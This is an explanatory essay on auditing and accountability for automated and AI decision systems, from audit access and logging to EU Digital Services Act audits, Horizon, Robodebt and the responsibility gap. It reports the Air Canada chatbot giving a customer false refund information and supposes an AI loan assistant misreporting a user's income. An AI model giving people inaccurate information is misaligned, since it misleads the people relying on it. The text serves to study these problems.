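An examiner with black-box access can choose a system's inputs and see its outputs, but not what happens in between. An examiner of the scoring system might submit 200 pairs of invented applications that differ only in whether the applicant's income is regular, and measure the gap in scores. *Accountable Algorithms* cites a similar study of online advertising, which found that changing a user's gender changed the advertisements shown, including those for high-paying jobs. The researchers could not identify the mechanism or tell whether the result held beyond their data. Black-box tests also leave most possible inputs untried, and an applicant who differs only slightly from the tested ones may get a very different result.

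White-box access also lets the examiner see the system's code and, if the model learned from data, its weights, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. The examiner can still run every black-box test, but can use this information to choose better ones. For example, if the code treats all incomes above €80,000 alike, one test covers them all. But people reading code can miss problems. Programmers have held annual contests to write malicious code that looks innocent, and back doors have gone unnoticed for years in commercial security products that experts had reviewed.

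*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors should have access to a model's weights. Nobody can simply read a large model's billions of weights, but auditors could use them to search systematically for inputs that make the model fail, or train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. The paper also recommends "outside-the-box" access to material such as documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. *Can AI be Auditable?* adds that external audits may require interviews with the people involved.

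In the courier's case, access to documents and staff would probably be more useful than access to the model's weights. Black-box tests could show that irregular income lowers the score, and the code could show by how much. But only the design papers, or the analyst who wrote them, could show whether anyone had compared the penalty with actual default rates. An examiner who suspected a fault in a language model that many banks use would have more reason to ask for the weights.

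### Outputs that vary and systems that change

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same model might label the courier's earnings as income in one run and as gifts in the next. *Accountable Algorithms* recommends that programs derive all their random numbers from one recorded starting value, called a seed, so that anyone with the seed can replay the run. An operator might try many seeds and keep the one whose result it liked. To prevent this, the seed can combine a number from the applicant with one the operator committed to in advance.

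A seed may not be enough to reproduce a large language model's output, because small rounding differences between computers can change it. Storing the summary itself is safer. An examiner can then check the score against the stored summary, and run the model another hundred times to estimate how often it makes the same mistake. An error rate of five in a hundred would be important to know about, and the log entry for a single decision could not reveal it.

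Outside suppliers can also change a model. The scoring company uses its language model over the internet, so the developer could update the model in April and withdraw the version that read the courier's statements in March. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording the exact version and how the company obtained it, but nobody can rerun a version that no longer exists. The scoring company would need a contract that requires the developer to announce changes and keep old versions available for as long as disputes may arise. Without such terms, even a determined applicant may get nothing. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian who could not obtain information on how software calculated rental subsidies because the system was a third party's intellectual property.

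AI agents, programs that use a model to plan and carry out several steps on their own, are even harder to trace. Suppose the bank replaced its fixed procedure with an agent that chose which services to consult. It might buy a payment history for one applicant and search the web for another. Each service would log only the request it received, so no log would contain the whole path. *From Traceability to Justifiability* quotes a design principle from the US standards agency NIST that security-relevant actions should be traceable to the entity on whose behalf they occur. Every request from the bank's agent would therefore need to carry a shared case number and the bank's identity.

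The wider aim, called decision provenance, is to trace the data that lead to a decision, and the decision's later effects, across all the connected systems. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the software that recommends posts on the social network X, notes that earlier research set out what should be traceable but did not map where tracing fails in a large, deployed recommender system.

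### Privacy and trade secrets

Complete logs create privacy and surveillance risks. The courier's account statements may reveal her health, her religion or whom she lives with, and Cobbe and colleagues warn that law enforcement agencies or surveillance programmes could take an interest in such records. A common compromise is to put hashes and redacted summaries in the log and keep the full data under stricter control. However, a plain hash would not hide the courier's score, which is a whole number between 0 and 1,000, because anyone with the hash could calculate the hashes of all 1,001 possible scores and find the match. A cryptographic commitment prevents this by mixing in a secret random value.

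Similar techniques can protect trade secrets. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that each company in a supply chain publish signed references to its records, with version numbers and hashes, so that an auditor can verify that the records fit together without reading the confidential parts. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a system for government access to encrypted data under rules that may themselves be secret. The system would let the public verify that the records obey the rules, prevent officials from back-dating records, and make deletions accountable. These methods protect secrets well, but they work only if the organisation agrees, or is required, to build them in.

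### The Horizon convictions

In the British Post Office scandal, important records existed, but the people who needed them could not see them. The Post Office required its branches to use Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu that did not use AI. The subpostmasters who ran the branches generally had to cover any shortfall in their accounts. When Horizon showed shortfalls they could not explain, the Post Office demanded the money and prosecuted many of them.

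Fujitsu kept a log of known errors in Horizon, and its staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The log could have helped a defendant show that a shortfall matched a known fault. Remote access meant that an entry in a branch's accounts was not good evidence that someone at the branch had made it. The Post Office denied for years that remote access was possible, and when a group of subpostmasters sued, it resisted disclosing the error log. In December 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled that errors in Horizon had caused false shortfalls.

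The law of evidence made the missing records more damaging. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required proof that a computer was operating properly before a court could admit a statement it had produced. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, which the *Law Gazette* describes as the Post Office getting its way. Since the repeal, criminal courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. *Computer Weekly* points out that the party without access to the system therefore had to identify the fault. The Post Office had access through Fujitsu, but no matching responsibility to reveal what might be unreliable.

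Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, according to the *Law Gazette*. GRIP's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence* gives a lower figure of 736 for those the Post Office itself prosecuted. Courts overturned some convictions, and an Act of Parliament in May 2024 quashed many others.

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on possible changes to the legal presumption on computer evidence, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that in February 2026 the Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to restore section 69, so that prosecutors would have to offer a reasonable demonstration that their hardware and software were reliable. The presumption was still in place on 10 March 2026, when a member of the House of Lords called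 it an "absurdity", according to Hansard. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that a minister, Lord Stockwood, has said work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion".

According to the *New Law Journal*, the ministry attributed the wrongful convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. The presumption was indeed not the only cause, since a prosecutor who conceals an error log might also conceal it during a test of reliability. But a duty to prove that Horizon worked would have given the courts a reason to ask for the log before convicting anyone. The ministry has also suggested that the law might need to distinguish ordinary digital material, such as text messages, from evidence generated by software. A shortfall reported by Horizon would belong to the second group, as would the courier's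 score if it were used as evidence in a criminal case.

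## What can an audit establish, and what makes an auditor credible?

Good records make a system auditable, but someone still has to examine them and reach a conclusion. Hauer, Krafft and Zweig's *Overview of transparency and inspectability mechanisms* distinguishes disclosing information about a system from letting a third party test it. The courier's scoring company might state that its formula predicts default correctly nine times out of ten. An outsider could check this only if the company let them run past applications with known outcomes through the formula.

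An audit is an independent, evidence-based examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, ending in a conclusion. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) quotes a looser definition from a 2026 MIT Press book by the Marquand House Collective, which calls an audit a "rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the claims, expectations or standards that apply to an AI system. A bank's product team could meet that definition by checking its own work. Diakopoulos would call this an evaluation rather than an audit, because conflicts of interest may compromise the information an audit produces.

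### From scope to follow-up

Suppose the bank hires an auditor to find out how often it refuses people because of somebody else's debts. The bank and the auditor first agree on the scope, meaning which systems, duties and months the audit covers. If it covers only the scoring formula, the auditor won't examine how the data supplier matches payments to names, where the mistake in the courier's file arose.

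The auditor also needs a criterion, because a measurement alone doesn't establish whether the bank has passed. If eight in every 1,000 refusals rested on another person's record, the bank would meet an internal target of at most ten in 1,000 but violate a law that forbids any refusal based on false data.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) lists the techniques for gathering evidence that auditors adopted from financial auditing: inspecting documents, watching a procedure, interviewing staff, asking third parties for confirmation, and repeating a procedure independently. In the courier's case, confirmation from the landlord who reported the missed rent would be the most useful, because the bank's file shows only that the record arrived under the courier's name.

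*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) distinguishes control-based tests, which examine the procedures meant to ensure compliance, from substantive tests, which examine the results. A control-based test would check whether the bank has a way of catching mismatched records and whether staff follow it. For a substantive test, the auditor might draw 1,000 refusals at random and trace the records behind each one.

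If 8 of the 1,000 sampled refusals rest on somebody else's record, the rate in the sample is 0.8%. The rate among all refusals could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.6%, so the auditor could not be confident that the bank meets a limit of 1%. If the bank refuses 20,000 people a year, 0.8% is 160 people. The audit would not identify most of them, and it would reveal nothing about the courier's refusal unless her application was in the sample.

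The auditor then states a conclusion and how much confidence it deserves. With limited assurance, an auditor reports only that it found no sign of a material error. With reasonable assurance, it affirms that the organisation complies, which takes much more evidence. Someone then has to decide whether to publish the report, and someone should check later whether the bank has fixed the problem. A bank that commissioned the audit voluntarily could skip both steps.

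### What auditors examine, and who they are

Diakopoulos describes three things an audit can examine: the model, the application and the governance around them. In the courier's case, an audit of the language model would measure how often it labels earnings as gifts. The model could easily pass that audit while the bank continued to refuse people because of other people's rent. An audit of the application would cover the whole loan procedure, including the cut-off of 600 and the lack of human review. A governance audit would look at who approved the system and who knew about its faults, and would rely more on interviews and case studies than on measurements.

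What an auditor can see also depends on its relationship with the organisation.

| Auditor | What it can usually see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal, such as the bank's own audit team | Code, data, staff and plans, often before launch | Outsiders seldom see the results and have little reason to trust them |
| Commissioned, such as a firm the bank hires | Whatever the contract or the law opens to it | The bank pays the fee and supplies much of the evidence |
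| Uninvited, such as a journalist or researcher | Outputs of a system already in use, and data from its users | It cannot see the design, and the organisation may dispute its methods |

Uninvited auditors have made some of the best-known findings about automated decisions. *Can AI be Auditable?* cites ProPublica's audit of COMPAS, software that the US justice system used to predict reoffending. The news organisation reported bias against defendants of colour. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of TikTok's explanations for recommending videos. TikTok displayed "You commented on similar videos" beside 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. An auditor who accepted TikTok's explanations as evidence would have missed this.

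Researchers without inside access can create simulated users or ask real users to donate their data. Diakopoulos considers donated data more realistic, and points out that a rigorous method leaves an organisation less room to dispute a finding. But uninvited auditors generally have to wait until a system is in use, when it may already have harmed people.

### Compulsory audits of large platforms

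The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines. Article 37 requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, to hire and pay an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The DSA also requires them to publish the audit reports. The audited duties include handling reports of illegal content, limiting targeted advertising, and assessing "systemic risks" such as harm to children or to elections.

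Most of these services are social networks, marketplaces and search engines, which use AI to recommend posts or remove content. The European Commission, the EU's executive, added ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Under the timetable in the audit rules, ChatGPT's first audit report should be ready by about the end of 2027.

The law has several safeguards for independence. According to Zornetta, an auditor must not have sold the company non-audit services in the previous twelve months, accept a fee that depends on the result, or serve the same company for more than ten years in a row. The detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) require the company to give the auditor access to its data, systems, staff and premises, and forbid the company to influence the tests. However, the company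 chooses the auditor and checks the auditor's independence itself.

For each duty, the auditor must reach a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", with a reasonable level of assurance, which the rules define as "high but not absolute". If the result is not positive, the auditor recommends remedies, and the company has a month to report what it will do. It may reject a recommendation if it explains why and describes another way to comply.

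### When the company supplies the criterion

Many duties in the DSA contain words such as "timely" or "frequently", which an auditor cannot test without a more exact criterion. Under the Commission's rules, auditors are to base their criteria on the company's own benchmarks.

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) describes how the accounting firm EY audited Facebook under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). EY copied the text of the law as its criterion and added "management's definition" where one was available. Its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, stated that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. Facebook defined "timely" handling of a complaint as within 72 hours. Users counted as "frequently" posting illegal content once they reached seven infringements in a year, which led to a 24-hour block. Holznagel found no case in which EY called one of Meta's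 definitions inadequate.

The rule against showing minors advertising based on profiling is a clearer example. It applies when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is under 18. Solarova and colleagues found that the auditors of Facebook and Instagram judged this by the age the user had stated. A thirteen-year-old who claims to be an adult counts as one by that criterion, so the platform could pass while profiling many children. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had validated its sorting of minors and adults "with reasonable accuracy", but published neither a method nor an accuracy figure.

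Under the Commission's rules, an auditor who finds that a company meets its own benchmark but doubts the benchmark should answer "positive with comments". This is a weak check, because the company still counts as compliant. Letting auditors choose the criteria also has drawbacks. Zornetta reports that large auditing firms warned beforehand that it would make reports harder to compare and could undermine auditors' independence.

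Holznagel replies that the criterion is the law itself, so an auditor has to interpret it, as a court would. Different auditors may then disagree, which he considers useful while the meaning of a new law is unsettled. FTI Consulting, which audited the social network X, went some way towards interpreting the law by applying published readability tests to X's terms and conditions. Holznagel's position seems better, provided auditors state their interpretation openly. Publication has some value even when the auditor defers to the company, since a regulator can now object to Facebook's 72 hours.

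### What the published rounds concluded

The companies published the first 19 reports in late 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG had carried out 17 of the audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). The table gives results from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG is itself a large supplier in the market it assessed. The figures for individual duties exclude duties on which auditors reached no conclusion.

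| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

Counts of negative opinions in the first round of audits differ. KPMG's 84% corresponds to 16 of the 19 reports, whereas Compact's *From regulation to reality*, by KPMG staff, counts 18 by including qualified opinions. The overall opinion is a crude measure of compliance, because failing a few duties out of dozens can make it negative. Zornetta's figures for individual companies are more informative. Booking.com met 33 of the 80 duties that applied to it and failed 17, and its auditor could not reach a conclusion on the other 30.

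Wikipedia's audits show how much the results can depend on the form of the audit. In the first round, Wikipedia met all 77 of its duties. In the second, with the same auditor, it had the highest share of negative opinions of any service. Its practices may have worsened or the auditor may have become stricter, but part of the change comes from how the opinions were counted. The auditor gave one opinion on each article of the law, and KPMG applied that opinion to every duty in the article.

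Zornetta reports that auditors found material inaccuracies in nearly all the platforms' transparency reports. Earlier readers had no way to verify such reports. In the second round of audits, 43% of the audit reports contained a negative opinion on compliance with the duty to notify people promptly of decisions about content and tell them how to seek redress.

The auditors examined the recommendation algorithms much less closely. The Commission's rules suggest testing algorithms with simulated environments or adversarial methods, but in its report on YouTube, EY expressly gives no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Holznagel found similar statements in reports by KPMG and Deloitte. He calls this "a white flag", since harm from recommendations was one of the main reasons for the law.

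Recommender systems are hard to audit because they change constantly. KPMG's auditors could see that TikTok offered users options for changing their recommendations, but could not establish that the options had worked throughout the year, and gave TikTok a negative conclusion. YouTube's auditors compared recommendations before and after changing the settings and reached a positive conclusion without giving a measure of the effect. Solarova and colleagues suspect that the audits reward confident claims over admissions of uncertainty. They read only the public versions of four reports, and the confidential annexes may describe better tests. They recommend having simulated users interact with a platform repeatedly, which could show whether a setting still works months later.

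### Withheld opinions and a change of auditor

Auditors often gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. EY did this for 14 provisions in its audit of Facebook, including those on systemic risk. The auditors reasoned that the Commission might hold important evidence they had not seen. Albert adds that they probably feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

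Holznagel replies that the law has no exception for duties under investigation, and that EY recorded Facebook's full cooperation. The auditors' argument would also justify withholding an opinion on any duty, since any auditor may later turn out to have missed something. That is why the law requires a high level of assurance rather than certainty. If auditors withhold an opinion on duties under investigation, the audit reaches no conclusion on the duties where there is most reason to suspect a breach.

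FTI Consulting did give opinions on X despite an open investigation, and was the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk. It found that X had not properly assessed how its content recommendations, advertising and use of data contributed to such risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the data risks but could not produce it. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation, and hired another firm, BDO, for the second round.

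BDO withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was investigating. KPMG's analysis shows that all the conclusions BDO reached on individual duties were positive or positive with comments, although its overall opinion was negative because of the number of investigations. Albert argues that X chose an auditor it could expect to stay silent. The switch from FTI to BDO does not prove this by itself, since X was free to change firms and other EU audit rules require rotation. FTI was also not always the stricter auditor, since it found that X gave researchers proper access to public data, which the Commission had disputed in its preliminary findings.

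In 2023 the European Commission predicted that publishing the reports would bring a "step-change" in transparency and accountability and let the public compare companies. Albert noted in December 2025 that the Commission had still not formally addressed the withheld opinions. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, describes how the Commission and national regulators searched the first reports for recurrent risks. The Commission has also called for evidence for a general evaluation of the law.

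### Do audits change what organisations do?

*Can AI be Auditable?* quotes Michael Power, a British scholar of accounting, who argued in 1996 that auditing is "an active process of making things auditable". On this view, organisations reshape themselves so that an auditor has something to check. If the courier's bank expected an audit of human review, it might require an employee to tick a box beside each refusal. The auditor could count the ticks, but they would not show that anyone had thought about the applications.

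Some of the DSA audits fit this description. Platforms must assess the risks of a major new feature before launching it. Albert found that at least three first-round auditors recommended a clearer internal policy on when such an assessment is needed, instead of saying that a particular feature had needed one. The share of positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79%, but this could therefore reflect either better conduct or just better paperwork.

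Still, some of the reshaping helps users. KPMG reports that platforms introduced contact points and support for more languages partway through the audited year. If nobody had adapted the system for examination, the courier would have no log of her refusal. Power's argument is most useful as a warning about measures that are easy to check but have little to do with the harm.

Another worry is that audits mainly reassure people. *Can AI be Auditable?* also quotes the accounting scholar Brian Pentland's 1993 claim that auditing turns something "inherently untrustworthy" into a form the public can be comfortable with. So far, more than four in five of the DSA reports have carried a negative overall opinion, so they have offered little general reassurance. But readers can easily take a positive conclusion to mean more than it does. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital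 Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, point out that the reports do not address whether companies are keeping users safe.

Critics also doubt that auditors can judge the clients who pay them. Many of the accounting firms already had business relationships with the platforms, according to Zornetta, and few other organisations have the expertise. FTI's negative findings show that a paid auditor can be critical, but X's response shows how easily a company can replace one. Solarova and colleagues mention state-funded auditing bodies and compulsory rotation as neglected alternatives. State funding would address the problem more directly, because under rotation the company could still choose each new auditor.

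Even a credible finding may achieve little. Diakopoulos, citing Costanza-Chock and colleagues (2022) among others, argues that audits do not guarantee accountability, because other people must understand and use the information they produce. He also quotes a warning by Birhane and colleagues (2024) that some of AI's effects on society "are not amenable to audits". For example, a yearly audit may miss effects that take years to appear.

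In the third round of DSA audit reports, some of which were still unpublished on 1 December 2026, the auditor FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger their privacy. FTI rejected that argument, but only a regulator or a court can order Pornhub to change its practice.

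## Who has to answer for an AI system that many parties built?

An auditor who traced the courier's refusal to another person's rent payment would have found the mistake, but the companies involved could still disagree about which of them owes her an answer. The data supplier could truthfully say that it only sells records and refuses nobody, the scoring company that the bank chose the cut-off of 600, and the bank that it relied on a specialist's score.

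### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson preferred to judge officials individually, by what they contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores what the person could have known or prevented, and blaming the whole organisation, because that leaves no individual responsible.

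In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the problem to software. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Programming errors, missing hardware safety locks and poor testing all contributed. Nissenbaum also described three other barriers to accountability: people accept bugs as a fact of life, software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them, and people blame the computer, as a bank employee does when telling the courier that "the system" declined her.

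AI systems also have many interacting components. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) calls this difficulty "many things". In the courier's case, the language model might leave a field blank when it cannot classify a payment, and the scoring formula might treat a blank as zero income. She would then get the wrong score even though both components worked as their makers intended. Coeckelbergh adds that the parties may have an interest in misrepresenting their contributions, so asking them is not enough.

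### Is there a responsibility gap?

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a machine does. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could have known what would happen. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own behaviour, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can fully predict or control it. That means neither is responsible, and the machine can't be responsible either.

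The argument does not apply directly to the courier's scoring formula, because the formula is fixed. It applies to some extent to the language model, which might label her earnings as gifts for reasons that nobody at any of the companies foresaw. Speed can have the same effect as learning. Coeckelbergh's examples include automated missile defences, which may have to react before a person could decide.

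But even if Matthias is right about moral responsibility, somebody can still have a duty to answer, because that duty can come with a role or with the decision to deploy the system. A hospital director has to account for a surgical error that she did not commit and could not have predicted. The bank did not control the label on the courier's earnings, but it did control whether to decide on a score alone, and it knew that such systems make mistakes. It can be asked why it accepted that risk and what it arranged for the people it would wrongly refuse. Novelli and colleagues point out that an actor can be accountable without being morally responsible, as under strict liability, where the law requires no proof of fault.

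On this view, the bank has to justify the system's unpredictability, among other things. If nobody could defend using a system that no person can predict or stop, the bank has a reason not to use it. Coeckelbergh also bases the duty partly on the people affected, who may demand reasons for what others do to them. The courier can therefore demand reasons before anyone has worked out which company caused the error.

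However, the reply does not show that anyone deserves blame for the wrong label, and the bank may be able to defend its decision to deploy the model even if it does not know why the model failed in her case.

### Blaming the nearest person

Even when someone is blamed, it may be the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied accidents in automated systems, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. She found that blame tended to fall on the operators closest to the failure, even though they had limited control over how the system behaved. She called such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

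A few selected accidents cannot show how often this happens. Experiments by Awad and colleagues (2020) support the narrower claim in their paper's title, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Coeckelbergh lists the software developers, the car's manufacturer, Uber, the person in the car, the pedestrian and the state regulator as parties who might be responsible. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture.

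### Does a human reviewer make anyone more answerable?

The bank could require an employee to approve every refusal, so that the courier would have a person to ask. Ben Green examined 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies require, and that the policies let agencies and suppliers avoid accountability for the systems they chose.

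The experimental evidence is more mixed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, found no general tendency among their Dutch participants to follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. But a reviewer who sees only the score of 540 has no basis for disagreeing with it. Review adds to answerability when the employee has the courier's file, enough time to read it and the authority to reverse the decision. If any of these is missing, review mainly gives the bank an employee to blame.

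### Four ways to assign the duty

The law can settle in advance who has to answer, for example by naming a senior person. Since 2016, senior managers at British banks have had written statements of their responsibilities. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB Bank, £81,620 over a failed move to a new computer system. A supplier had done much of the work, but Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised the supplier properly. The case did not concern AI, but a regulator could treat a bought-in scoring system in much the same way.

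The law can also make the deployer answer alone, divide the duty along the supply chain, or make several companies answer jointly. EU data protection law imposes a joint duty when two organisations decide together why and how to use personal data. People can then exercise their rights against either one, regardless of the two organisations' contract.

| Who must answer | What the courier gains | Who could still say "not us" |
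|---|---|---|
| A named senior manager at the bank | Someone with the power to change the cut-off or suspend the system | The manager, by showing that she took reasonable steps, and the three other companies |
| The bank alone | One place to complain, at a company she knows | The scoring company, the model developer and the data supplier, even if only they can explain the error |
| Each company for its own part | Answers from those who know most about each part | All four, if the error arose between the parts or she cannot tell whose it was |
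| All four jointly | A full answer from whichever company she asks | None of them to her, though they may argue among themselves afterwards |

Joint duties look best for the courier, but they could require a model developer with thousands of business customers to explain loans it knows nothing about. Making only the bank answer fails when it lacks the information, as the German lender did in the SCHUFA case. A combination of the two seems better. The bank would owe the courier an answer, and she would not need to know that the other companies exist. Those companies would owe the bank whatever information it needs to answer her, and a named manager would be responsible for getting it. The bank would have to secure this information by contract before anything went wrong, because a supplier has little reason to volunteer it afterwards.

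### An airline and its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a deployer tried to deny responsibility for its own software. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The chatbot also linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after the journey, and Air Canada refused the refund.

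The airline argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

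For Rivers, it was enough that Air Canada had put the chatbot on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Rivers did not need to know who had built it or why it gave that reply. The decision does not bind other courts, and a screenshot of the false statement gave Moffatt an advantage over the courier.

### Agents that act for users

The chain grows again when the customer also uses AI. Suppose the courier asks an AI assistant to find her a loan. It fills in applications at five lenders, an agent at one of them asks about her income, and the assistant reports her turnover instead of her profit. The chain now includes the company that runs the assistant, and also the courier, because she delegated the task.

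In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt compares this with the law on human agents, such as brokers, who act for someone else. That law relies on incentives, monitoring and enforcement, which he expects to work less well on software that acts very fast and makes decisions people cannot interpret. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways to tie an agent's actions to a person or company, so that a lender dealing with the assistant could find out who that is. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) would add digital credentials that record who authorised the agent and within what limits.

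These credentials could show that the courier allowed the assistant to apply for loans of up to €12,000, but not whether she, the assistant's provider or the lender's badly worded question caused the wrong figure. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) described risks that arise only once the parts work together, and signing each part would not remove them. A reasonable starting point is that users answer for their instructions, and companies that offer agents answer for how the agents carry them out.

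### Robodebt

Answers about Australia's Robodebt scheme were hard to obtain, even though it involved neither machine learning nor a long supply chain. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used simple arithmetic to claim that people on welfare benefits owed it money. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as their earnings for every fortnight. If this exceeded the earnings the person had reported, DHS asked for evidence. If the person did not disprove the figure, DHS demanded repayment.

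Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 between July and December, lost her job, and received benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no earnings. Averaging spreads her wages over the whole financial year, at A$500 a fortnight, so she appears to have failed to report that amount each fortnight while she was on benefits. DHS staff had used averaging before, but only rarely and usually with other evidence that the person's income was steady.

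Officials knew of the problem before the scheme began, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that such debts might not be consistent with the law. DHS's own analysis that year found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount. When DSS objected in January 2015, DHS removed the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from a draft brief for the minister, Scott Morrison.

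The version Morrison signed in February still stated that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March did not mention averaging and stated that DHS would not change how it assessed income. The committee approved it. In a pilot that year, about 60% of the people DHS tried to contact did not respond.

By January 2017 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, and several forums were asking about its legal basis. None got a straight answer:

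- **The acting head of DHS** asked for legal advice on averaging, which the department had never obtained. The Royal Commission found that Kathryn Campbell, the permanent head, stopped the work because it might reveal to the Ombudsman that the scheme was unlawful.
- **The Commonwealth Ombudsman**, who investigates complaints about government, asked DSS for its legal advice. DSS had just obtained a new opinion that defended averaging as a "last resort". It first withheld the 2014 advice, then sent both with a false explanation that DHS had changed the process in between.
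- **The Administrative Appeals Tribunal** ruled in March 2017 that averaging did not give DHS enough evidence for a debt. DHS did not appeal, and continued to use averaging on other people.

The Ombudsman's April 2017 report relied heavily on DSS's assurance that the scheme was lawful. Both departments then cited the report in the scheme's defence, which made DSS's assurance look like an independent finding.

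The government also reduced the automation in early 2017, requiring an employee to complete a manual step before the system used averaging to calculate a debt. The debts were still unlawful because the method was the same. Colleen Taylor, a DHS compliance officer, had been raising concerns since early 2016 and wrote to Campbell directly in January 2017. The Royal Commission found that Campbell did not engage with her concerns.

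In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful. That November the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear path to review, that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and that the government consider a body to audit automated decision-making.

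According to SBS's *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog*, the government wrongly took about A$721 million from around 400,000 people. In 2020 it cancelled the debts and promised refunds. The class action settlement that the Federal Court approved in 2021 is often valued at A$1.8 billion, but most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and only A$112 million was compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

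### What happened to the officials

In a sealed chapter, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, including Morrison, who had since been prime minister, and Campbell. In April 2024 the anti-corruption body decided to take no action. Its inspector then found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and the body reconsidered its decision.

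The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) found that Mark Withnell of DHS and Serena Wilson of DSS had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Withnell by misleading DSS officials in 2015 and Wilson by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared Morrison, Campbell and two others of corrupt conduct. The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because a criminal court could not use key admissions it had obtained through its power to make officials answer.

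The Royal Commission thought Morrison should have asked why the need for new legislation had disappeared between February and March 2015. The National Anti-Corruption Commission disagreed. It said that the heads of both departments had in effect guaranteed the proposal, which was one of 51 in the same budget submission, and that ministers have to rely on such guarantees. It also reasoned that if he had asked, DSS would probably have told him that it now understood the scheme better.

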